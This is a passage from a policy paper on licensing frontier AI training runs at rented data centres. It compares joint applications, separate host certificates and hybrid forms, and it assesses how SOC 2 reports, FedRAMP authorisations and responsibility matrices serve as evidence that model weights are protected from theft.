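The great advantage of a joint application is that the reviewer can question the host directly. A developer cannot honestly vouch for how a host's executives would behave, and it may never have seen the procedures that would restrain them. With the host on the licence, the reviewer can ask it for those procedures, ask it who has access to the management plane, and penalise it for a false answer.

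### Several hosts and rival secrets

A joint licence is unwieldy if a developer uses several hosts. With three hosts, four companies would have to agree on every page of the application, and a change at one site could reopen the approval for all of them. Airports avoid this problem by having one security programme with a separate agreement attached for each area. A developer could likewise hold one licence with a separate annex for each host, visible only to the developer, that host and the reviewer. The developer would have to remain responsible for the links between sites, because no single host controls them.

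Replacing a host could still take too long. Airports normally have to request a change to their programme at least 45 days before it takes effect, and TSA has 30 days to answer. Waiting 45 days would take up half of a 90-day run. The airport rules have a faster route for unexpected changes, in which the airport notifies TSA within six hours and uses interim measures that TSA finds acceptable. That route would suit a problem like a broken lock better than a move to another company's building. A developer that might lose its host should ask the reviewer to approve a reserve site before the run starts.

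Secrecy between competitors is a harder problem. The kind of application Belfield proposes would show a host what a rival developer was building and when, and the host's part of the application could reveal to the developer how the host protects other customers.

The companies could instead file separately with the reviewer and share only the annex that divides their tasks. The host needs to know that it must destroy failed drives, but not what the model on them can do. This arrangement puts more work on the reviewer, who would be the only person who could see both plans. If the developer's confidential plan relies on the host inspecting visitors' bags and the host's plan doesn't include this, neither company would notice the gap. The shared annex should therefore list every task that one company expects of the other, even if the reasons are confidential.

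### Liability and the host's reasons to refuse

A joint licence has to specify who pays the penalty for a security failure. The broadest option is joint and several liability, which would let the licensing body recover the full penalty from either company. A host would then be liable for a theft by one of the developer's researchers, which it could do little to prevent. Most hosts would presumably refuse this term or charge heavily for it.

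Making each company liable only for its own tasks is fairer, but it makes blame hard to assign when the companies share a control. In a hypothetical case, a drive full of unencrypted checkpoints disappears on its way to the shredder. The host should have reported the serial number of every drive it destroyed, but it missed one. The developer should have encrypted the drives and compared the host's reports with its inventory, but it did neither. Each company can truthfully say that the theft would have failed if the other had done its job.

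The airport rule offers a reasonable compromise. The developer would be responsible for the whole plan unless it could show that the host was at fault and that the developer had done all its own checks. The host would be directly responsible for its own tasks. In the missing-drive case, the developer would have no defence and the host would also be liable, so the licensing body could penalise both.

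This defence should affect only who pays. If a host's failure leaves the weights exposed, the reviewer should be able to stop the run even when the developer did everything right, because the danger is the same. The developer could then recover its losses from the host under their contract.

New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which would buy about 35 minutes of computing at $1.25 billion a month and would hardly influence either company. DORA ties its penalties to turnover, so they grow with the provider.

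Even with limited liability, a host has reasons to stay off the licence. Signing would subject it to inspections, penalties and paperwork for one customer, and it might have to explain a failure it could otherwise have settled privately. A host that also builds models has another reason, since refusing to sign could stop a competitor's training run without breaking any contract. A host could also block an application the developer made alone, if the licence required terms the host wouldn't accept. But a joint application gives the host a stronger veto, because it can object to the licence itself as well as to particular clauses.

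Hosts also have reasons to sign. A host that refuses gives up a very large customer, and one that has invested in the developer would also lose as a shareholder. These incentives may be enough in most cases, but a licensing system shouldn't depend on them. The government could require any host that rents out computing above the licensing threshold to sign for its own tasks on standard terms. To do this, it would need the same legal power over hosts that direct oversight would need.

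The better form of application for a run probably depends on how much the host controls. Where the developer runs its own machines on a leased single-tenant site, a sole application with a strong contract seems adequate, provided the reviewer can enter the building. A hyperscaler controls many more layers, so it should at least sign an annex covering its tasks. The case for signing is stronger if it also trains rival models.

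A company that trains on its own computers would hold both roles, so there would be no contract to inspect and no customer with a reason to check the host's work. DORA does not let supervisors designate providers that serve only their own corporate group. A training licence shouldn't copy that exemption, and the reviewer may need to examine the company's data centre division as closely as an outside host. A host that serves several developers would have to repeat much of the same evidence if it signed a new annex for every customer, which is the main argument for giving the host its own certificate.

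## Certifying hosts separately from developers

A host certificate is an approval that a host holds in its own name, usually for a particular building, and that several developers can rely on. If three developers rent halls on one campus, the licensing body examines the gates, the guards and the management plane once, and each developer's application covers only its own part of the work. No authority issues such a certificate for model weights today, so this is also a proposal, but the American government has approved cloud services, overseas data centres and rocket launch sites separately from the companies that use them.

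### Proposals to license hosts

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has proposed something close to a two-licence system. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that an American regulator issue a training licence to developers whose models exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The regulator would issue a separate compute licence to cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Compute licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

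ControlAI's compute licence is meant to stop a host's customers from using large amounts of computing power for unregulated AI development. A weight-security certificate would instead protect those customers from theft, including theft by the host's staff. One licence could serve both purposes. The proposed regulator could set standards for physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats, but the proposal doesn't say which of these a host would have to meet.

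The threshold also suits the first purpose better. NVIDIA's H100, a common training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so about a hundred of them would need a licence. Running flat out, they would take more than three years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A threshold this low might catch a developer that splits a run among many small hosts. For weight security during training, it would send inspectors to hundreds of sites that could never host a frontier run. (Small sites can still hold a finished model and serve it to customers, so a licence that continued after training might have to include them.)

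The legal duties that Heim and colleagues propose for hosts come closer to a security certificate. They call hosts "securers" and compare them with data centres that handle health records or defence data and are already legally required to take security precautions. They suggest enforcing the security duty through a charter or registration, modelled on banking, where an American firm can't accept federally insured deposits without a charter. Under an equivalent rule, a host would need a charter to rent out computers for a frontier run. Registration alone would be weaker, since the government would know which hosts exist but couldn't necessarily refuse one.

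Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing hosts as governments license operators of critical infrastructure, with investigations and spot checks. Their main worry is that hosts and developers will collude. If a host owns part of a developer, or is the same company, both profit from fast progress and have a reason to file false reports together. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny for such pairs, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly rules that keep hosts sufficiently independent of their customers. A host that broke those rules could lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips. Anthropic's three big suppliers have all invested in it, so a certifier would have to consider both the danger that a supplier copies Anthropic's weights and the danger that the same supplier covers up Anthropic's failures.

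The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill introduced in December 2024 that expired without becoming law, would have required much less of hosts. It defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The owner would have had to report only the data center's location and the owner's name, which would have given a reviewer no evidence about its security. Developers would have had to protect the weights, following standards that two federal security agencies chose or wrote.

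The bill's two thresholds were also poorly matched. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer running its chips at 40% of their theoretical speed could reach that total in 90 days with roughly 32,000 H100s, which have a combined capacity of about 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. The owner of such a site would not have had to report it, because that capacity was only a third of the facility threshold. A certificate scheme should therefore base its facility threshold on the smallest site that could complete a licensed run in a reasonable time.

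Three bills under discussion in Congress in late 2026 would regulate frontier AI more strictly, but none of them seems to be built around hosts:

- **SAFE AI Act.** The sponsors' announcement, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from "frontier labs". It does not mention the companies that house the labs' computers.
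- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced this bill on December 3. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, but the developer would need approval to release a model, which comes after training.
- **FRONTIER Act.** The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the storage of a model among the possible sources of catastrophic risk, which could bring in a host's disks. But it refers to storage by a "frontier developer". The sponsors have since revised the bill.

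Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package would impose duties on data centres for purposes other than security. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), sites drawing 25 megawatts or more would have to report their water and electricity use and details of their backup power. Federal agencies would publish the figures every year, and the bill would void confidentiality clauses that prevented this. A host with a security certificate might then have to disclose information, such as how much backup fuel it stores, that its certifier would rather keep from attackers.

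### One cloud approval for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the best-developed example of approving a host once for many users. The US government set it up in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The traditional route works like this:

1. The cloud company draws a boundary around the service it wants to sell and writes a security plan for everything inside. It chooses a baseline of Low, Moderate or High, which currently means 156, 323 or 410 controls from NIST's catalogue.
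2. It finds a federal agency that wants the service and will sponsor it.
3. An accredited independent assessor, whom the company pays, tests the controls and reports any failures.
4. The agency decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. If so, it signs an authorisation to operate.
5. FedRAMP's office reviews the file and lists the service in a public marketplace.
6. Other agencies read the same file and sign their own authorisations without repeating all the tests.
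7. The company scans for weaknesses every month, reports the results and undergoes a new assessment every year.

Each agency makes its own decision using shared evidence. Under the 2022 law, an agency must presume that the assessment is adequate, but it remains responsible for its own security and can demand more if it can show a need. A training licence could copy this rule almost unchanged. The reviewer would presume that the certified parts of a building match the certificate's description, and would have to give a reason for re-examining them.

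The cost of authorisation is a minor obstacle for a large host. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. At Anthropic's original SpaceX price, $3 million buys less than two hours of computing. The time required is a bigger problem. Companies have commonly needed a year or more to complete the process, long enough for a developer to finish four 90-day runs. At one point the wait for FedRAMP's final review alone exceeded a year.

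The 2025 reforms mostly aimed to speed up approvals. FedRAMP's parent agency said that summer that it had cut the final review to about five weeks, and the programme approved more than 100 services in the fiscal year, over twice as many as the year before. In March, the programme had announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x. Companies on this route don't need an agency sponsor, and they replace much of the written security plan with automated checks that software can read and repeat. The programme piloted the route first at the Low level, then at Moderate late in the year. It planned to open both levels more widely in 2026 and to leave High, the level closest to what frontier weights need, until later.

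Automated checks suit a training site's computer systems much better than its physical security. Software can confirm every hour that storage is encrypted or that firmware matches an approved version, but it can't confirm that the guard at the loading dock searches people's bags. A host certificate that copied FedRAMP 20x could therefore be fast and up to date for the computer systems while still relying on old inspections of the building.

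FedRAMP also assumes that the cloud company wants to protect its customers' data. Its baselines include many controls against dishonest employees, but they offer much less protection against executives who want a copy of a rival's model. A high FedRAMP level would help a reviewer assess the risk from technicians and administrators, but it would help little with the last row of the invented threat statement, in which senior executives order a theft.

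### Security conditions on overseas data centres

Export controls give the government more leverage over hosts, because an operator that fails to meet the conditions may not get its chips. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, opened its "validated end user" scheme to data centres. Sellers had needed a separate licence for each shipment of advanced chips to many countries. Under the scheme, a data centre operator could apply for approval once and then receive chips without those licences.

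The application required the host to describe its ownership, its physical and electronic security, its supply chain, and its current and expected customers. The host also had to accept visits from American officials. A developer planning to rent the machines was involved only as a name on the customer list.

The "diffusion rule" of January 2025 went further by creating two new approvals for data centre operators, according to Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export Control* (2025). A "universal" approval let a company from the United States or one of 18 close partners build in most of the world. A "national" approval covered one country and limited the total computing power there.

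The universal approval also had location limits. An American company with the equivalent of a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed no more than 250,000 outside the United States and its close partners, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those other countries. These limits concerned where computing power was located and would have applied regardless of how well a building was guarded. Anyone relying on such an approval as evidence of security would have had to separate the location limits from the security conditions.

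The part of the rule most relevant to weight security was a new licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An exception would have covered companies from the close partners, but only if they stored the weights in a facility that met the rule's security requirements, which drew on FedRAMP's High baseline. This is probably the closest any government has come to making a facility's security a condition for holding frontier weights. The requirement applied only to exports, so a developer training in Texas on a Texan host's machines would not have needed a licence.

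The rule never took effect in practice. Enforcement was due to begin on May 15, 2025, and some security requirements were to follow in January 2026. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

Individual deals replaced it. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, requiring buyers to show adequate security procedures. Negotiated conditions can suit an operator much better than a general rule does. But outsiders usually can't read them, so a developer comparing a site in Abu Dhabi with one in Riyadh could not tell from the permissions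 alone which was better protected.

The episode also shows the risk of relying on certificates. An operator that started preparing for a universal approval in early 2025 found four months later that the approval no longer existed. A licensing body that accepts other authorities' permissions as evidence needs a rule for what happens when one of them ends during a run.

### Launch sites and rockets

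American space law divides responsibility for a launch between the site operator and the company that flies the rocket. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the site operator, which can be a company or a local government, under Part 420 of its commercial space rules, and licenses the rocket company under Part 450. The site operator controls public access, stores explosives safely, and schedules its customers so that one company's work does not endanger the public while another is working nearby. The rocket company is responsible for the flight.

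Three features of this system would carry over well to data centres.

A launch site licence lets the operator offer each launch point only for the types and weight classes of rocket that the FAA considered in the application. A host certificate could likewise be limited to a named building, accelerator generation and kind of service, so that approval for virtual machines would not automatically extend to bare metal.

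The site licence also doesn't authorise any launch. Camden County in Georgia obtained a site licence for a planned spaceport in December 2021, but any company launching from there would have needed its own licence, with its own safety review. Local voters rejected the purchase of the land a few months later, and no launches took place. Certifying a data centre would similarly make it available to licence applicants without authorising any training there.

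Finally, Part 450 requires a written agreement between the rocket company and the site operator on what each will do. Licensing them separately doesn't remove the need for a responsibility matrix. Without one, each might assume the other was clearing the area.

A rocket company that flies only its own vehicles from its own private site doesn't need a site licence. For example, the FAA examines SpaceX's launch site in southern Texas as part of the vehicle licence. The equivalent in AI would be Google training models on its own machines. The exemption avoids duplicate paperwork, but it is safe only if the examination of the site is as thorough as a site licence review would be.

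The comparison is limited because both companies usually find out about a failed launch at once, while a copied checkpoint may leave no trace. A data centre certifier would therefore have to look for failures that neither the host nor the developer has noticed.

### What a certificate saves

The main argument for certificates is that the licensing body can reuse the same evidence. As an invented example, suppose that examining a building takes 60 days of a reviewer's time, examining what one developer does there takes 20 days, and keeping a certificate up to date takes another 20 days a year.

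| Licensed runs at the site in a year | Joint application for each run | One certificate plus an application for each run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 days | 100 days |
| 2 | 160 days | 120 days |
| 4 | 320 days | 160 days |

A host's certificate recovers its cost by the second licensed run. Some frontier campuses have only one large customer, which may do only one or two licensed runs a year, so the certificate might save little or nothing there. The saving would be largest at a hyperscaler's shared campus.

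Reusing one certificate also makes it more likely that a serious weakness goes unnoticed. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the weakness, four independent reviews would all miss it once in 10,000 times, while a single review would miss it one time in ten and leave all four developers relying on the same mistake. The difference is smaller in practice because real reviews are never fully independent, since the same officials would probably use the same checklist. Still, it would be sensible to use some of the 160 days saved in the last row to have a second team examine the host without seeing the first team's conclusions.

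Specialisation is a good reason to certify hosts separately from developers. Inspecting a data centre requires knowledge of doors, firmware, cooling systems and guard rotas, while inspecting a developer's plan requires knowledge of training code and the ability to tell whether two hundred researchers really need access to checkpoints. Few people know both, and a licensing body that needed such people for every application would soon run out of them. Separate approvals let it build two smaller teams, each of which repeatedly sees the same kind of problem.

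Certificates could also reduce how much competing hosts and developers must reveal to each other. A host would show its guard schedules, access rules and treatment of other customers to the certifier once. Each developer would see the certificate's scope, its limits and the list of tasks left to the customer. The developer would send its own plans directly to the licensing body rather than through a competing host.

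A certificate also weakens a host's veto over a joint application. The developer no longer needs a certified host's signature for the building, although the host can still refuse to rent out the machines. A licensing body could reduce this remaining power by requiring certified hosts to confirm standard facts about a customer's site within a fixed number of days.

### When the certified site is not the rented one

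The strength of a certificate depends on how closely the rented machines resemble the ones that the certifier examined. Cloud companies sell hundreds of services in dozens of places, and under FedRAMP an approval covers only what is inside the boundary. A customer can easily combine an approved service with an unapproved one. In this invented example, a developer relies on a host's certificate for a 90-day run:

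| What the certificate covers | What the developer rents | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hall A | Halls A and B | Inspect Hall B and the cables between the halls |
| Virtual machines | Bare metal on the same chips | Examine how the host restores firmware between customers |
| Confidential mode switched on | Confidential mode off, to save time | Treat the host's administrators as able to read the weights |
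| Protection at RAND's SL3 | A run that the licence requires to meet SL4 | Ask for the additional measures and test them |
| The host's own maintenance staff | A contractor's staff, since June | Check the contractor's vetting and access |

These differences can all arise without dishonesty. A sales team may offer Hall B because Hall A is full, and the developer may never have seen a floor plan. The safest rule is to treat anything outside the certificate's wording as unexamined and require the developer to list every such difference in its application. The host should confirm the list, since it may be the only company that knows where the machines are.

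Certificates also go out of date. If a certifier visits once a year, a 90-day run has about a one-in-four chance of including a visit. The other three-quarters of runs would rely on evidence that could be up to nine months old on the first day. Meanwhile, the host replaces failed machines daily, installs new firmware and hires new technicians. A short check just before the first weights arrive would be more useful for a run of this length than a second full assessment each year, because it would examine the machines the developer is about to use.

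Shared certificates are most awkward when the certifier has to withdraw an approval. Suppose a flaw like Fabricked appears in a processor used at a certified campus where four developers are training models. If a two-week stop wastes about $575 million in rent for one run, stopping all four could waste $2.3 billion. The companies would all press the certifier hard to let the runs continue. It should decide in advance which kinds of failure suspend the whole certificate and which affect only one hall, one processor or one customer. Otherwise, a certificate will become harder to withdraw as more developers rely on it.

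### Large hosts and lenient states

Certification tends to favour large companies. It costs roughly the same and takes about as long whether a host has one building or forty, and hyperscalers already employ people whose main job is preparing for audits. A newer company like TensorWave or Nscale might wait a year for its first certificate while larger competitors signed up the available customers. If only three or four hosts held certificates, developers would have fewer hosts to choose from, and some of those would be their rivals.

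Certification seems to give large hosts a real but manageable advantage. If Heim and colleagues are right about the benefits of shared security spending, a market with fewer hosts might be safer. A certificate could also help a small, well-protected host by giving developers who have never heard of it some reason to trust it. The licensing body could reduce large hosts' advantage by certifying individual buildings instead of whole companies, scaling its fees to the size of the site, and setting itself a deadline for decisions. It could also let an uncertified host take part in a joint application, so that no host needs a certificate to enter the market.

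Recognition between countries is harder to manage. A country that wants data centres has a reason to approve them leniently, and a host has a reason to build where approval is easiest. Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's system for regulating frontier AI, and that countries without this approval lose the right to import advanced chips. The threat of losing chips would give governments a strong reason to set up such a system. But it would also make approval so valuable that refusing it could cause a diplomatic crisis, and the agency might pass a weak system to avoid one.

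Approving a country's whole system also provides little information about any one building in it. If a licensing body accepted every certificate from an approved country, it would be relying on the agency's judgement of the government, the government's judgement of the host and the host's account of itself.

Many rockets in the United States launch from federal ranges, which have their own safety staff. The FAA accepts a range's safety work if it finds that the work meets the FAA's own requirements. A licensing body could treat foreign certificates in the same way. For example, it might accept a country's checks on guards and visitors but examine firmware itself. It would also need the right to visit the host's building, and a host that refused would lose recognition regardless of what its own government had certified.

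### Choosing between the forms

For most rented training, combining the legal forms looks better than using any one of them alone. One combination leaves the developer as the only licence holder and puts the largest hosts under direct supervision, as DORA does for banks' technology suppliers. Another, modelled on the launch rules, gives the host a certificate for the site and the developer a licence for the run, and both sign an annex that divides the tasks and lists every difference from what the certifier examined. This second arrangement seems best for a hyperscaler with several frontier customers.

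A licensing body would have no certified hosts in its first year. It could begin with joint applications and certify the host's part of each successful one, so that later developers can use the certificate. FedRAMP's traditional route works similarly, with other agencies reusing the file from the first agency's approval. The first developer would face most of the delay, so the licensing body might have to offer it something in return, such as a faster decision on its next run.

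| Form | Who answers to the licensing body | What a second developer can reuse | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole application | The developer, for everything | Little, beyond standard contract clauses | The developer may be unable to enforce the host's promises | A leased single-tenant site where the developer runs its own machines |
| Joint application | The developer for the whole plan, the host for its own tasks | Some of the host's evidence, if the host files it again | The host can veto the application, and changing hosts is slow | A host with one large customer, especially if it also builds rival models |
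| Separate approval | The host for the site, the developer for the run | Nearly all the evidence about the site | Tasks can fall between the two approvals, and one mistake affects every customer | A shared campus that rents out the same configuration repeatedly |
| Hybrid: sole application, with direct supervision of the largest hosts | The developer for everything, and supervised hosts for answering the supervisor | The supervisor's findings, as far as it can share them | Smaller hosts escape supervision, and the supervisor may only be able to recommend changes | A market in which a few hosts serve nearly all developers |
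| Hybrid: host certificate, with a signed annex for each run | The host for the site and its tasks in the annex, the developer for the rest | Everything that the annex does not change | More documents to keep consistent | A hyperscaler with several frontier customers |
| Hybrid: joint application that becomes a certificate | Both companies at first, then as under separate approval | Nothing for the first run, then most of the evidence about the site | The first developer bears most of the delay | The first years of a licensing system |

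## Assessing controls the applicant does not own

Under any of these forms of licence, the reviewer has to judge safeguards that the developer relies on but does not run. A developer can demonstrate its own access rules. For the host's guards, firmware and administrators, it can usually offer only documents that other companies wrote for other purposes, mostly to satisfy business customers. Those documents are present practice. Using them to license a training run is a proposal, as is this procedure:

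1. List every inherited and shared control in the responsibility matrix, broken into tasks, and name the company that does each task.
2. Find evidence for each task.
3. Check that the evidence covers the buildings and services the developer will actually use.
4. Check the evidence's dates and exclusions.
5. Confirm that the developer does its half of each shared control.
6. Decide what to do about each gap.

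A reviewer has to start with the list of controls, because one who starts with the host's reports will tend to examine whatever those reports cover and may never notice that a control is missing.

Evidence also varies in strength. A contract clause shows what the host promised, and a written policy shows what its staff are supposed to do. An outside test shows what they did, at least in the cases tested.

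### SOC 2 reports

The first document an applicant attaches for its host will probably be a SOC 2 report, which contains an accounting firm's opinion on the host's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Many hosts also publish a SOC 3 report, a shorter version without the test results. A reviewer should ask for the full Type 2 report.

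The company under audit writes its own controls and the commitments that the auditor measures them against, so an auditor can truthfully report that a company meets a weak commitment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives itself three days to remove a departing employee's access, according to its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025). That may be fine for METR, but at 1 gigabit per second, someone with three days of access could copy the hypothetical trillion-weight model about 16 times.

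Management also chooses how the report treats suppliers, according to AICPA text in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022). There are two methods:

- **Inclusive:** the auditor tests the supplier's relevant controls too, and the opinion covers both companies, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains.
- **Carve-out:** the company describes what the supplier does and which types of control it expects there, but the audit leaves the supplier out. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* sets out what such a report must contain.

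METR carved Amazon, which hosts its testing platform, out of the audit. The auditor found METR's controls suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, provided that Amazon applied the controls METR assumed. METR listed only two of these, guarding the data centres and destroying old hardware. The platform also runs on Amazon's computing, storage, database and permissions services, but the list omits firmware, virtualization and Amazon's own administrators. If a developer attached a report like this, the reviewer would learn almost nothing about the management plane.

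METR's report also excludes developer sandboxes and "non-production accounts". Many developers would call a training cluster non-production, because customers never use it. A developer's report with the same boundary could leave out the weights.

An inclusive report would suit a licence better, but it is hard to get. The audit firm Linford & Co explains that the supplier's management must sign its own assertion and the auditor must test the supplier's controls. A hyperscaler with thousands of customers has little reason to do this for each, though a host with one very large customer might agree. Most applicants will therefore have to submit their own carve-out report and the host's report. Schellman, another audit firm, suggests checking whether the supplier's auditor gave a clean opinion, whether the auditor found exceptions that matter to the customer, and which controls the supplier expects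 the customer to operate.

Auditors call those expected tasks *complementary user entity controls*. They might include removing former employees' accounts or switching on encryption. In the 2018 *SOC 2* report for ColoHouse, a data centre company, the auditor states that it did not evaluate these controls. A host can therefore have a clean report while its customer stores every checkpoint unencrypted. The reviewer should copy each of these controls into the responsibility matrix as a task for the developer.

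Even a good Type 2 report depends on samples. Suppose a host approved thousands of requests for administrator access during the year, 2% of them improperly, and the auditor checked 25. The chance that the sample contained no improper approval is 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 60%. This matters less for a bank that wants to know whether its supplier is generally careful than it does for model weights, because one improper approval might be enough to let someone steal them.

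### Suppliers behind the host

Hosts also rely on suppliers. According to its *2025 Type 2 SOC 3 Report*, OVHcloud relies on another company for data centre hosting. ColoHouse's report shows that it relied on Digital Realty for physical security. DC BLOX, which runs data centres, relies on a firm called Weiser for physical security and monitoring, according to its *2025 Type 2 SOC 3 Final Report* (2025).

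In a hypothetical chain, a developer's report carves out its cloud host, the host's report carves out the landlord, and the landlord's report carves out the guard company. All three reports could be clean and accurate even though no auditor had tested the guards. The reviewer should therefore trace each task to the company whose staff do it. If the guard company has no report, the reviewer has no evidence that the guards are vetted, even if every company above it has a clean report.

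### Sites, services and dates

Oracle's *System and Organization Controls (SOC 3) Report* (2024) shows how specific an audit's scope can be. It covers more than a hundred services and dozens of regions from April to September 2024, but Riyadh only for the last two months, from July 31. It lists no region in Texas, so a developer could not use the report as evidence for the Abilene campus, which opened later.

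Oracle lists services and regions separately, and notes that the services available depend on the region. A reviewer who finds "Compute" in one list and the right city in the other still doesn't know whether the auditor examined the machines the developer is renting. Auditors may also visit only some of the sites in scope. The reviewer should ask the host which tests the auditor did at the building that houses those machines.

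An audit report can also cover the wrong dates. METR's auditor signed the report four and a half months after the date it describes, and by then METR had changed the main tool on its platform. The report discloses the change, but the auditor's opinion applies only to August 1. Similarly, a report on the year to September contains no evidence about a 90-day run that starts the following January.

Hosts often cover the time since their last audit with a *bridge letter*, in which management states, without outside verification, that nothing important has changed. Remote attestation can supply newer evidence about firmware, but someone still has to check for staffing changes, such as new guards.

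### Responsibility matrices and inheritance

A cloud company with FedRAMP approval fills in a customer responsibility matrix. For each control, it states whether a customer can inherit the control fully, partly or not at all, and describes what the customer still has to do. The matrix is probably the best ready-made starting point for the reviewer's list and for checking the developer's share of the controls.

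A host's responsibility matrix is weak evidence that anyone does the work it lists, because the host writes it to explain how duties are divided. The matrix also describes the standard service. If a developer negotiates a special cluster with its own storage machines, the matrix may still list the disposal of old drives as the host's job when the contract has given it to the developer. Customers also do not always inherit the controls available to them. For example, the host's encryption protects only the checkpoints that the developer puts in the host's encrypted storage.

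HITRUST, an American certification organisation that is strong in health care, goes a step further by letting customers reuse test results. A company preparing for certification can import its provider's result for a requirement instead of going through the same test again. HITRUST's *Shared responsibility for… AI?* sorts the 44 requirements of its AI security certification this way:

| Inheritance | Requirements | Example |
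|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | Restricting access to AI models |
| Partial | 21 | Logging what goes into and out of an AI system |
| None | 19 | Agreeing on security requirements in a contract |

HITRUST says 57% of the requirements will be at least partially inheritable. This is a maximum, because the provider has to take part in the inheritance programme and must have had these requirements assessed. Most of the 57% are only partially inheritable, so the customer still has work to do. HITRUST's separate figure of 85% is the share of requirements in its assessments that health companies may be able to inherit from a certified cloud.

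The table also fits frontier training badly. A hospital that uses a model through a cloud service can sensibly let the provider restrict access to it, but a frontier developer made the model and has to decide who may download it. HITRUST certifies companies that provide AI platforms or applications, but not software that is built but not installed. A developer could hold a valid certificate for its chatbot, and the reviewer would learn nothing from it about the next model, which is still in training in another building. Certificates last one or two years, long enough for several training runs.

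A licence should copy HITRUST's distinction between *dual* and *joint* responsibilities. Under a dual responsibility, each company does its own version of a task, such as assigning security roles to its staff. Under a joint responsibility, the companies do one task together, such as agreeing a contract. A matrix that marks both simply as "shared" hides this difference. The reviewer should ask for two sets of records for a dual responsibility and one document with both signatures for a joint one.

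### The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, issued separate auditing guidelines for each kind of company that supplies or uses AI. Under the guidelines for hosts, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), auditors should check that the host has assigned an owner to every control, reviews its responsibility matrix at least once a year, and physically protects the buildings where training takes place.

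The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) fit a developer that rents computers better than the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). Although the developer is the host's customer, the AIC guidelines address organisations that use other companies' AI services. The MP guidelines tell auditors to confirm that training environments are within the scope of independent audits, which would catch the problem with "non-production" systems. They also tell auditors to check how the developer manages the responsibilities it inherits from its cloud host.

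Under the model provider guidelines, auditors should verify that records of physical entry to the data centre "can correlate to model access events". This check is particularly useful on a rented site because the host has the door records and the developer has the checkpoint access records. If a technician opens a cage at 3:00 and someone reads a checkpoint on a machine inside it at 3:05, neither company will see the connection unless they compare their records.

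A reviewer should still borrow from the customer guidelines, which warn organisations against relying only on providers' audits and call for contracts that include a right to audit.

The guidelines have weaknesses as evidence, however:

- **They are general.** An auditor should "verify controls around data storage", for example, but has no pass mark to apply. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same host.
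- **They can count the same test twice.** To confirm that a host does its share of the work, the auditor looks at outside reports such as SOC 2. An applicant that submits a SOC 2 report and an audit under these guidelines may really have one set of tests.
- **Some checks concern tampering rather than theft.** Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of checkpoints shows whether someone has altered a file. A thief who copies the file leaves the fingerprint unchanged.
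- **One entry for hosts is wrong.** Under the control for monitoring AI models' outputs, the checks are about keeping clocks synchronised. An auditor could complete all of them without opening an output log.

The release also includes a questionnaire of 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). If no outside party checks the host's answers, the reviewer should treat them as the host's own claims.

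### Confirming the developer's half

The Journal of Accountancy pointed out in 2016 that a customer is still responsible for risk after getting a supplier's audit report. For shared controls, the developer's part is also easier to check, because the developer, as the applicant, deals directly with the regulator and does not have to protect the secrets of the host's other customers.

The reviewer should ask for records instead of policies. For failed drives, the reviewer could pick ten serial numbers from the developer's inventory and look for them in the host's list of destroyed drives, which would reveal any that went missing. The reviewer should also pick ten from the host's list and look for them in the inventory, which would reveal drives the developer never knew it had.

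The reviewer should test the handover between the companies separately, because each company's records can look perfect even when a message to remove a former employee from the entry list takes a week to arrive. The reviewer can choose a few employees who left recently and compare the date each one left with the date their badge stopped working.

### Pooled audits

In a pooled audit, several customers appoint one team to inspect a supplier they all use. European banks and insurers have audited large cloud companies this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allowed pooled audits as a way to save effort for both customers and suppliers. Under the same guidelines, banks were not to rely solely, over time, on suppliers' certificates and reports for critical functions.

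The main advantage of a joint assessment over a SOC 2 report is that the customers write the questions. Three developers on one campus could ask how the host restores firmware and who can change settings from the management plane, and send engineers who would understand the answers. The host would have to admit assessors only once.

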